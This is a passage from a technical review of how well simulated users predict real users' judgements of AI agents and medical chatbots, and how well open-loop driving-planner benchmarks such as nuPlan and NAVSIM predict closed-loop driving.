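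1. Extract a profile from the recorded conversation, the uploaded files and the finished work. It describes what the user wanted, their constraints and preferences, how they write, and when they would stop.
2. Start a new session with the user's original first message and files.
3. Before each later message, give the simulator the profile, the new conversation so far, and the current state of the work, including the text of files and any error reports.
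4. Let the simulator give feedback or end the session, with instructions to accept work only when there is evidence that it is sound. Stop after 30 user messages at the latest.

SWE-Together, a programming benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2026, reconstructs recorded sessions with developers. Its simulated developer keeps to the original task but adapts its feedback to what the new agent has done.

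A profile preserves the user's aims but lets the wording change. In the packing example from the first section, the profile would record that the user had only hand luggage, because she mentioned it in her complaint. A new assistant could then learn this by asking. But if she never said where she was going, the simulator would still have to refuse to answer or make something up.

The log also mixes a person's character with their reactions to the old agent. Someone who dealt with a bad agent will have complained a lot, so the profile may describe them as hard to please. The simulated user will then keep complaining even when the new agent does good work.

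### Ten deliberate defects

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether several proposed scores for simulated users fall when the simulation is bad. They created ten kinds of faulty user. Some favoured one agent, carried over the original user's complaints, approved broken work, stopped too early or revealed all their requirements at the start. Others pursued a different goal, dropped the user's constraints, wrote in another style, changed language or debugged the agent's code for it. The researchers compared each faulty user with a normal one built from the same session and working with the same agent. They counted a defect as detected if at least one measure in a scoring suite fell by a statistically reliable amount.

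SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten defects, and a third suite, VISTA, detected five. None detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. VISTA gave higher scores to users who approved broken work. In comparisons between groups of normal users and groups that had this defect throughout, even the VISTA measure that separated them best scored the normal group higher only about 1% of the time.

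Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then introduced their own suite, which detected all ten defects. The result is less impressive because the same team chose the defects and designed the suite, and because a suite with more measures has more chances for one of them to fall. A detected defect may also have only a small effect on scores. The best measure of individual sessions scored the normal version higher than the version that stopped too early in only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In another test, which pooled five kinds of defect, a threshold strict enough to exclude 95% of the faulty sessions also excluded 90% of the normal ones.

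The new suite measures fidelity at three levels, each scored from 0 to 100. The first measures whether simulated users' reactions rank agents in the same order as real users' reactions do. The second compares simulated and real users as populations, for example by how often they report a fault. The third measures whether each simulated user keeps the goal, constraints and manner of the person it represents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied the suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in 23 languages.

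| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population of users | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench (τ-bench's successor), GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

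No simulator was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena ranked the agents most accurately, but two of the profile-based simulators represented individual users much better. The ranking column matters most to someone choosing between agents, and it contains the lowest scores.

These scores partly reflect Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings. It is the number of pairs of agents in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The nine agents in this test form 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's tau was 0.67, which, if there were no ties, means 30 pairs were in the right order and six in the wrong order. For the profile-based simulator with Sonnet 5, tau was 0.44, or 26 right and ten wrong. A developer relying on even the best simulator would therefore misjudge one pair of agents in six. The reference ranking is also imperfect, because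 it comes from a language model's estimates of how satisfied real users were.

A simulated user can fail to distinguish between two agents. In one example, a simulated user asked for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. It called both agents' results perfect, although one agent produced the image files and the other supplied only prompts for making the images elsewhere.

Another simulated user asked for a Windows program that displays a customisable crosshair over a video game. It named the exact line of code to change, while the real user had only complained that the display wasn't updating. Simulated users like this help the agent with the hardest part of its task.

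Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also give an example of a goal that changed. A beginner wanted a YouTube channel on a topic in high demand, and chose alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. This counted as a major departure under the new suite, but received full marks on measures from VISTA and SWE-Together. The real user had no topic in mind at first, and seems to have picked one that the original agent suggested. If the new agent suggested different topics, the same person might well have chosen differently. It isn't obvious which rating was right, because people often work out what they want during the conversation.

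### Medical advice, with and without people

In customer service, the test ends with the agent's action on a database, but when people ask a chatbot about symptoms, the outcome depends on what they decide to do afterwards. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* after a 2025 preprint.

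Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any help they would normally use at home, such as a web search. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants.

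| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% with each model | Under 44.2% with each model |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |
| Simulated patients using a model | Better than real people | Better than real people |

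The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The model users did no better than the control group on the other question either, although a developer who saw only the first row of the table might expect the chatbot to help nearly everyone.

The transcripts show two places where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began with only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. Participants then often left the right condition out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while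 participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

This is the same mistake as in the two-stage example in the first section. A full written scenario gives the model a neat starting point that people rarely provide. The test also leaves out the last stage, in which the person decides what to believe.

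The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients varied less realistically than people did, and that their results correlated only weakly with people's. In principle, a simulated patient should still capture both losses, since it has to describe its symptoms and then choose an answer. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted people's results no better. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions related to a scenario for which people using the same model scored below 20%.

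All three models date from spring 2024, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing symptoms and making clear which suggestion matters most. More medical knowledge could have done little to close the gap, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given all the facts. An improvement would have to come from the conversation itself, and on this evidence a developer can't rely on simulated patients to measure it. The trial also asked healthy people to imagine symptoms. Someone who is actually ill can describe how they feel in more detail, but may also be frightened or confused.

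### What simulated users are good for

Participants in *Lost in Simulation* spent roughly 200 hours in total, at 35 to 40 minutes each, testing one agent on 18 tasks. With simulated customers, a developer can run all of τ-bench after every change to the agent. A simulated customer can also start afresh with the same instructions every time, while a person can't repeat a task as if for the first time. Measuring pass^8 with people would therefore take eight different participants for each task, and the result would mix the agent's inconsistency with differences between the participants.

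Simulations can also reproduce some features of how people use a product. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had a language model imitate each of them. The simulated shoppers took a similar number of turns and gave similar feedback on the design. Their decisions about whether to buy anything also largely matched those of the real shoppers, with an F1 score of 0.9. (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that were predicted.) That score is hard to judge without knowing how many people bought something, because if 82% did, a simulator that always bought would also score 0.9. Only about 2% of the simulated shoppers chose the same product as the person they imitated. Sun and colleagues think the method is promising for testing designs quickly,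 but on these results Amazon couldn't use it to predict which products a new version of Rufus would sell.

A simulated user can also reveal a failure without being typical of real users. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking for a simulated customer who gave the correct details, the developer has found a real fault. If one version of an agent scores much higher than another on the same tasks with the same simulated customers, that is reasonable evidence that it is better, especially if the difference persists when another model plays the customer. Smaller differences are much weaker evidence, since even the best simulator in the table put six of 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

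Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. The second step need not be very expensive. With one person for each of τ-bench's 165 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate of 64% is about seven percentage points, half the gap between the rate with people and the 77.8% from the simulator with the highest rate. A company with that result would have enough evidence not to promise that its agent settles three-quarters of customers' requests.

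## Driving planners: how well replayed scenes predict closed-loop driving

The planner in a self-driving car decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. It usually produces a trajectory, which is a list of positions with a time for each, and a controller turns this into steering, braking and acceleration. A fraction of a second later, the planner produces a new trajectory from updated input. For some planners, the input is a map and a list of nearby objects, while end-to-end planners work directly from camera images.

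A driving log contains a sensible trajectory for every scene, the one the human driver took, whereas a recorded conversation has no answer to a new question. Researchers can score a planner by its distance from the driver's trajectory or let it drive in a simulator, which takes much longer. Several teams have compared the two kinds of result and found correlations ranging from strongly positive to negative.

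### Two scores from one set of recordings

nuPlan, a public benchmark, offers both tests. As Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*, the team recorded 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, then built a simulator that starts from the recorded scenes.

In the open-loop test, the simulated car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes. The score depends mainly on displacement error, the distance between the car's planned position and the driver's position at the same moment. It also counts errors in heading, and it drops to zero for any scene in which the planned trajectory strays too far from the driver's.

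In the closed-loop test, the planner drives, while the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or adjust their speed by a simple rule. The simulator checks whether the planner was at fault in a collision, left the road, drove against the traffic or failed to make progress. The score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by the result of each check, so one bad failure can reduce it to zero.

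In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran a range of planners through both tests. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
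| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The surprise was IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, which was more than twenty years old and beat every learned planner in closed loop. It follows the middle of a lane and sets its acceleration by the formula

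dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* a safety margin. An engineer sets the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ by hand. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term approaches 1 and the car begins to brake.

For the first six planners in the table, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reactive traffic is −0.77. Six planners are too few to show that the relationship is generally negative, but a developer choosing by open-loop score would have picked one of the worst drivers. PDM-Closed's lead also calls for some caution, because it has an advantage that plain IDM lacks. It tries 15 variations of the IDM rule in its own small simulation and keeps the best, using a scoring function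 that closely resembles nuPlan's.

Dauner and colleagues show that open-loop and closed-loop scores can diverge within one scene. IDM took a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it did badly in the open-loop test and well in the closed-loop one. PDM-Open followed the driver's lane and got a high open-loop score, but when it drove, its small errors built up until it left the road. In another experiment, they cut IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of its usual value, which raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

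PDM-Hybrid, an earlier version of which won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, did well in both open-loop and closed-loop tests by treating them as separate problems. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each trajectory. PDM-Hybrid takes those two seconds from PDM-Closed and applies a learned correction to the rest. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop score unchanged, because the car never drove the corrected part of the trajectory.

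### Predicting the driver without seeing the road

Dauner and colleagues also trained a version of PDM-Open that received only the car's current motion, with no map or information about other vehicles. It scored 69 in the open-loop test, compared with IDM's 38.

Suppose a driver travelling at 12 metres per second sees a queue ahead and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, stopping after four seconds and 24 metres. A model that receives the car's speed and acceleration just after braking begins can predict the whole stop by assuming constant deceleration. It doesn't need any information about the queue, because the input already reflects the driver's reaction to it. In closed loop, no driver brakes first, so the same model would receive a steady speed of 12 metres per second and plan to continue into the queue. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model has learned to rely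 on an effect of the driver's decision (the braking) instead of its cause (the queue).

*Driving on Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for end-to-end planners. In an open-loop test on 14 recorded scenes, the camera-based planner DrivoR and two planners without cameras got results in line with their scores on other open-loop data. When the planners drove the same scenes themselves, DrivoR's lead grew substantially. The paper notes that the planners no longer received the human driver's recorded motion after the first planning step. But closed-loop driving doesn't always reveal the problem. In longer simulated drives with little interaction, a planner without cameras scored 32.2%, against 36.4% for DrivoR.

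A planner can also have a low displacement error when its trajectories are ones a car couldn't follow smoothly. For example, if its planned positions alternate between 10 centimetres left and 10 centimetres right of the driver's path, its average error is only 10 centimetres, but a controller that tried to reach each point would keep swerving. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) argues that such trajectories contribute to the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results, alongside the better-known compounding of errors.

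Guan and colleagues conclude in their survey that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving, but researchers still use it. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) compare planners on *WorkIng*, a dataset of motorway roadworks, by displacement error over two seconds and by the share of planned trajectories that would hit something.

### Judging where the trajectory leads

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that keeps the recorded scenes but no longer compares the planner's path with the driver's. As *BLUE* (2026) describes the procedure, the planner receives the sensor data from one real moment and produces a four-second trajectory. A standard controller and a simple model of a car's motion then carry out that trajectory in 0.1-second steps, while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. The test set has about 12,000 such moments.

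The evaluator sees where the trajectory leads, but the planner doesn't, because the simulator never asks it for another one. NAVSIM is therefore still an open-loop test, though it scores consequences instead of resemblance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its PDM score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

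NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route on a scale from 0 to 1.

A trajectory that passes every check and has a progress score of 0.8 gets a PDM score of (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92. If a corner of the car crosses the edge of the road, DAC becomes 0 and so does the whole score. If the car stays on the road but moves slowly, with a progress score of 0.2, the PDM score is (5 + 2 + 1) / 12, or about 0.67. Choosing a different lane from the driver's does not in itself lower the score, so a planner like IDM no longer loses points for a reasonable choice.

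### Pseudo-simulation: views the car might have reached

NAVSIM starts every trajectory from a place the human driver reached, so it doesn't test whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage that tests recovery without running a full simulation. This method became the basis of NAVSIM's second version.

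1. Before testing any planner, choose a set of positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. They lie half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres from the driver's line, and five metres apart along the road.
2. Give each position a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from similar human driving, and discard positions that already break the rules, such as those off the road.
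3. Draw what the cameras would have seen from each position. The team used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a mass of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints.
4. Test the planner on the original recorded moment, simulate its trajectory for four seconds, and note its score and where the car ends up.
5. Test the planner separately from each prepared view, and give more weight to the views nearest to where the car ended up.
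6. Multiply the first-stage score by the weighted average from the second stage.

The scores come from an extended version of the PDM score, which adds checks such as whether the car obeys traffic lights. It also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene, such as crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. In both stages, other cars adjust their speed in response to the tested car.

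The weight of a view at distance d from the end of the first trajectory is

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and the evaluator divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. The default value of σ² is 0.1. Suppose there are two views half a metre apart, and the car ends up 0.1 metres from view A and 0.4 metres from view B. With distances in metres, the weights are exp(−0.05) = 0.95 and exp(−0.8) = 0.45, which become 0.68 and 0.32 after division by their sum. If the planner scores 0.9 from A but drives off the road from B, its second-stage score is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0, or 0.61. With a first-stage score of 0.95, the final result is 0.58. The first stage alone would have made this planner look excellent.

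The weighting depends on a view being close to where the car would end up. But the rows are five metres apart along the road, so a car can be 2.4 metres from the nearest view and 2.6 metres from the next. The nearer view then gets more than 99% of their combined weight, even though neither is close.

Cao and colleagues compared their method, pseudo-simulation, with nuPlan's closed-loop simulator on 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.89 (Pearson's r, which measures linear fit rather than agreement in rank). The single-stage test reached 0.83, while displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. Most of the improvement over those two measures therefore came from scoring collisions, road-keeping and progress, and the second stage added less. Pseudo-simulation also needed about a sixth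 as many calls to the planner and simulator as closed-loop simulation.

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated. The 83 planners were variations on five basic designs, and they ranged from sophisticated planners to ones that just continued the car's current motion. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, as with DeepMind's agents. The team also used the comparison to choose how to combine the scores, so a stricter test would use planners that weren't included in it.

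The experiment compared two four-second stages with eight seconds of driving in the nuPlan simulator. The correlation of 0.89 shows that a test requiring less computation can largely reproduce nuPlan's results, but not that either test predicts driving on real roads. The planners also received exact object locations from the dataset and did not use the rendered images. The result therefore supports the choice of positions and the weighting, but it can't show whether a camera-based planner would react to a rendered view as it would to a real one.

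### Eight planners from published tables

Wang and colleagues at Bosch looked for evidence from a different closed-loop test, Bench2Drive. It has 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-game graphics, and its traffic reacts to the tested car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. The researchers searched published results for 15 planners, without running any themselves, and found eight with both a PDM score and a Bench2Drive score.

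| Planner | NAVSIM PDM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation is 0.90. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score over seven planners, although the values they list give about −0.14. A useful error measure would have a strongly negative correlation, because low errors and high driving scores are good. With only seven planners, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 differs reliably from zero. The 0.90 and −0.36 are also not directly comparable, because only three planners appear in both groups and the driving scores follow different rules.

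SafeDrive is the clearest exception to the agreement. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Among the eight, it had the best results for avoiding collisions (99.5), staying on the road (99.0) and keeping a safe time to collision (97.2). Wang and colleagues explain that it drives too cautiously, which lowers its NAVSIM score only slightly but leads to penalties for slow driving and timeouts in closed loop.

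That explanation is plausible, but their own data support it only weakly. SafeDrive's progress score on NAVSIM was 84.3, the third highest of the eight, and both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt overtook it in closed loop despite lower progress scores. The driving scores in the table also follow Bench2Drive's rules, which, as the same paper explains, count slow driving towards a separate efficiency measure and set a looser time limit. SafeDrive may have driven more cautiously in CARLA than on NAVSIM, or it may have handled its own accumulated errors badly. *SafeDrive* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks, but telling these explanations apart would require a record of how its failed routes ended.

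Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Seven of the eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 98.6, a range too narrow to predict much, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less. A simpler score that multiplied the scores for collisions, road-keeping and progress also reached 0.90.

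The correlation of 0.90 across eight planners is unlikely to be luck, but its strength is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The planners also range from UniAD, a well-known older design, to much newer ones, so both benchmarks partly measure the field's general progress. Among the top four on NAVSIM, which are the planners a developer would be choosing between, the correlation is only 0.6.

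Published tables are also hard to interpret because teams choose which results to publish and usually train one version of a planner on real images and another on CARLA images. A high correlation may therefore mean that good designs do well when trained for either benchmark. That helps someone choose a design, but a developer can't use it to predict from a good NAVSIM result how a particular trained planner will behave.

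### Longer drives and simple turns

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests and varied the length of the simulated drive. The correlation between the two scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the trajectory the planner produces.

They separated two causes. The first is that simulated images look different from the images the planner learned from. Changing only the images made the planners' trajectories much worse, but an adapter that corrected for the difference recovered most of the loss. The adapter can't fix the second cause, which they consider the main one. Open-loop training and scoring treat each trajectory as though the car will follow it to the end, but in use the car follows only the first part before the planner produces another, and other road users have moved in the meantime.

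*BridgeSim* averages over many kinds of scene. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied only ordinary turns of about 90 degrees at junctions. They collected 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild real recorded places in realistic images. They tested six published planners and one of their own, a lane-keeping model further trained on turns. Six of the seven have NAVSIM scores, although UniAD's is for a separately trained version.

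| Planner | NAVSIM PDM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' planner | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

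Across these six planners, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the share of turns passed is −0.09 on AlpaSim, 0.09 on Odyssey and 0.14 on HUGSIM. The planners' ranking also differs between simulators. WA-JEPA passed more turns than any other planner on HUGSIM but only 9% on AlpaSim. Planners did best on the simulator their developers had used or reported on, passing an average of 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. A developer checking whether an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving therefore has to specify the closed-loop test.

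NAVSIM's recorded scenes do include turns, and on 2,406 of them, four of the published planners produced a successful trajectory 86% to 95% of the time under a strict rule. Gao and colleagues found several reasons why these turns were so much easier. In about half of the scenes, the car was already turning and the planner only had to continue the motion. In the others, a planner could often go straight for four seconds without leaving the road. In one scene, the human driver turned 50 degrees to the right, while a version of garage that received no route information planned almost straight ahead. Its trajectory had an extended PDM score of 0.95, compared with 0.98 for one that turned. Removing the route lowered garage's overall NAVSIM score by less than half a point, but reduced its success rate on turns in the simulators by 7 to 29 percentage points.

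The second stage of NAVSIM's newer version doesn't solve this problem, because its views are still near the human driver's position and the planner never sees the result of its own trajectory. In AlpaSim junctions, for example, the point two seconds ahead on the garage planner's trajectory fell outside a one-metre corridor in 2% to 3% of cases when the car was on the human driver's path, but in 12% when garage had been driving by itself.

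The researchers then deliberately turned the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction. When the rotation was towards each planner's weaker side, three planners failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. In another test, the researchers reran 71 failed turns, correcting each new trajectory by the car's heading error, which was usually less than two degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns without incident, compared with only three when the same angles were applied in random directions.

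In nine out of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, so more realistic traffic would have made little difference to these failures. A test with frozen traffic could still have found them if it let the planner see and respond to the results of its own steering.

### When an open-loop gain carries over

The most encouraging evidence comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes a series of models of increasing size, all trained in the same way to predict how vehicles move. The researchers adapted the models to drive a simulated car along a route, among some vehicles that repeated their logged movements and others that reacted. As the computing used for training increased, open-loop errors and closed-loop failures both fell according to a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computing reduced each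 measure by a roughly constant proportion.

This is consistent with the nuPlan result. Dauner and colleagues compared planners with different designs, some of which got high open-loop scores by means that were useless or harmful when they drove. Waymo's models shared a design and a training method, so the larger ones had no new way to exploit the score, and their driving improved along with their predictions. Even within one family of models, however, the result may not hold for every kind of improvement. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which planners with more training data, or more computing time per decision, improved steadily in open-loop tests without reliably driving better.

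Training directly on the open-loop score is riskier. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which planners trained to raise their open-loop scores gave up some safety margin to make more progress. The PDM formula can reward this trade. A car that passes another with half a metre to spare can get full marks for avoiding a collision, and it gains points for progress if it goes faster. If the same planner drifts half a metre towards the other car in closed-loop driving, it has no room left.

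*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives an idea of how much open-loop gains can carry over to closed-loop driving. The researchers trained a component only to recognise trajectories with good open-loop scores, then used it to guide planners in closed loop. On NavSafe-∞, a set of 280 safety-related events from real driving logs, the success rate rose from 29.4% to 31.1%. In AlpaSim, the guided planner made more progress and left the road less often, but collided slightly more often.

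Bao and colleagues introduced NavSafe-∞ in 2026, which also allows a wider comparison. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each event starts with two seconds of replay, then the planner drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned planners handled 62% of the events, while a rule-based planner handled 81%, and that gains in open-loop scores didn't reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. Three years after IDM's surprising result on nuPlan, a rule-based planner had again beaten every learned planner in a closed-loop test. Part of the gap may exist because rule-based planners usually get exact positions from the simulator instead of having to find objects in camera images.

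An improvement in an open-loop score is therefore most likely to carry over to closed-loop driving when the new planner is a larger or better-trained version of the old one, the score measures consequences instead of distance from the driver's path, and nobody has trained the planner on the score. A difference of a few points between two unrelated designs is much weaker evidence that one drives better. In the turning study, a developer who kept only the top three of the six planners by NAVSIM score would have discarded garage and the team's own planner, the two that passed the most turns on both AlpaSim and Odyssey.

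## Driving simulation: traffic that reacts to the tested car

Suppose a recorded car travelled at 10 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. A planner under test drives the first car at 8 metres per second instead. In log replay, the second car repeats its recorded motion, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres every second and the cars collide after 7.5 seconds. A real driver who braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared, would match the slower speed in 2 seconds and lose only 2 metres of the gap.

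A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds. In this example, a planner that drives just over 1 metre per second slower than the recorded driver would be hit before the simulation ends. nuPlan's score counts only collisions that are the planner's fault, which removes many of these false alarms. But a collision from behind can also be a sign of a real fault, such as failing to move off at a green light.

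### False crashes and hidden faults

Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), at Lyft's self-driving division, found both problems in an early comparison. In *SimNet*, they trained a neural network on about 1,000 hours of driving logs to control the traffic. At each step, the network receives a bird's-eye picture of the scene around each road user and predicts that user's steering and speed. The planner then moves the tested car, and the process repeats from the new positions. The team tested one planner, which had learned to imitate human drivers, in both replayed and SimNet traffic.

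| Planner's errors | Log replay | SimNet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions from behind | 60 | 2 |
| Failing to drive on (passiveness) | 32 | 124 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions in replay were false alarms like the one above. In others, the planner did fail to start at a green light, and the recorded car behind drove into it. When the car behind can stop, such a failure counts as passiveness instead. These cases can't explain the whole increase in passiveness, because it rose by 92 cases, more than the total number of rear collisions.

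The researchers looked at the scenes and found that the planner wouldn't pull away from a junction while the cars around it stood still. In one example, it was waiting for the car behind to move. In a recording, that car moves because the human driver ahead has set off, but the planner had learned to treat the movement as a signal to go. Log replay had hidden this further case of causal confusion, because the car behind sets off at its recorded time whatever the tested car does. In SimNet, the car behind waits for the tested car, so neither moves.

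The figure of 124 may be too high because SimNet's cars also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that they have the same fault. If a simulated car in front fails to start at a green light, the tested car behind it has to wait too.

### Traffic that only watches the car ahead

nuPlan's standard reactive traffic uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rule that did so well as a planner. A car brakes as the gap to the one ahead shrinks towards the safety margin s\*, which depends on both cars' speeds:

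s\* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, a is its maximum acceleration, s₀ is the smallest gap the driver accepts, T is the time gap the driver likes to keep, Δv is how fast the car is closing on the one ahead, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

If the follower from the first example has s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1, b = 2, δ = 4 and a target speed of 15 metres per second, its safety margin is 2 + 15 + 7.1 = 24.1 metres, but the actual gap is only 15 metres. The IDM formula in the previous section gives an acceleration of about −1.8 metres per second squared, so the car brakes at once and eventually settles just under 15 metres behind the tested car.

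In nuPlan, as Karnchanachari and colleagues describe, each IDM car starts with its recorded position and speed, and IDM then controls its speed along the lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log, because the designers considered their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model. A recorded pedestrian can therefore walk into a car that has stopped where no car stopped in the recording.

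IDM cars respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane. They can't change lanes, steer round a stopped van or negotiate over a gap. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that IDM cars ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane, then brake too hard if it merges anyway. They also leave large gaps and yield early, so an aggressive planner can look safer than it is.

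A planner built on the same rule as the traffic may have an unfair advantage, since it can predict the traffic better than it could predict real drivers. This applies to PDM-Closed, which builds on IDM. But sharing a rule can also hurt the planner's performance. When IDM controls both the tested car and the traffic, neither responds to cars in the next lane, so they collide or brake abruptly when one suddenly appears in front. Hagedorn and colleagues found that more responsive traffic could raise the IDM planner's score by up to 12%.

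A learned planner's performance can also depend on the kind of traffic it was trained in. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate recorded drivers score between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic, which resembles their training data, but adapt poorly to IDM traffic. CaRL's own planner learned by trial and error among IDM cars and scored about 91 in both kinds of traffic.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

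Developers can replace IDM with a model that learns traffic behaviour from recordings. SMART, the model Hagedorn and colleagues used, works much like a language model. It divides movement into a vocabulary of 1,024 short motions and predicts each vehicle's next motion from the map and recent traffic movements. In their version, SMART receives the updated scene every half second, including the tested car's latest movements. Other models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into plausible paths.

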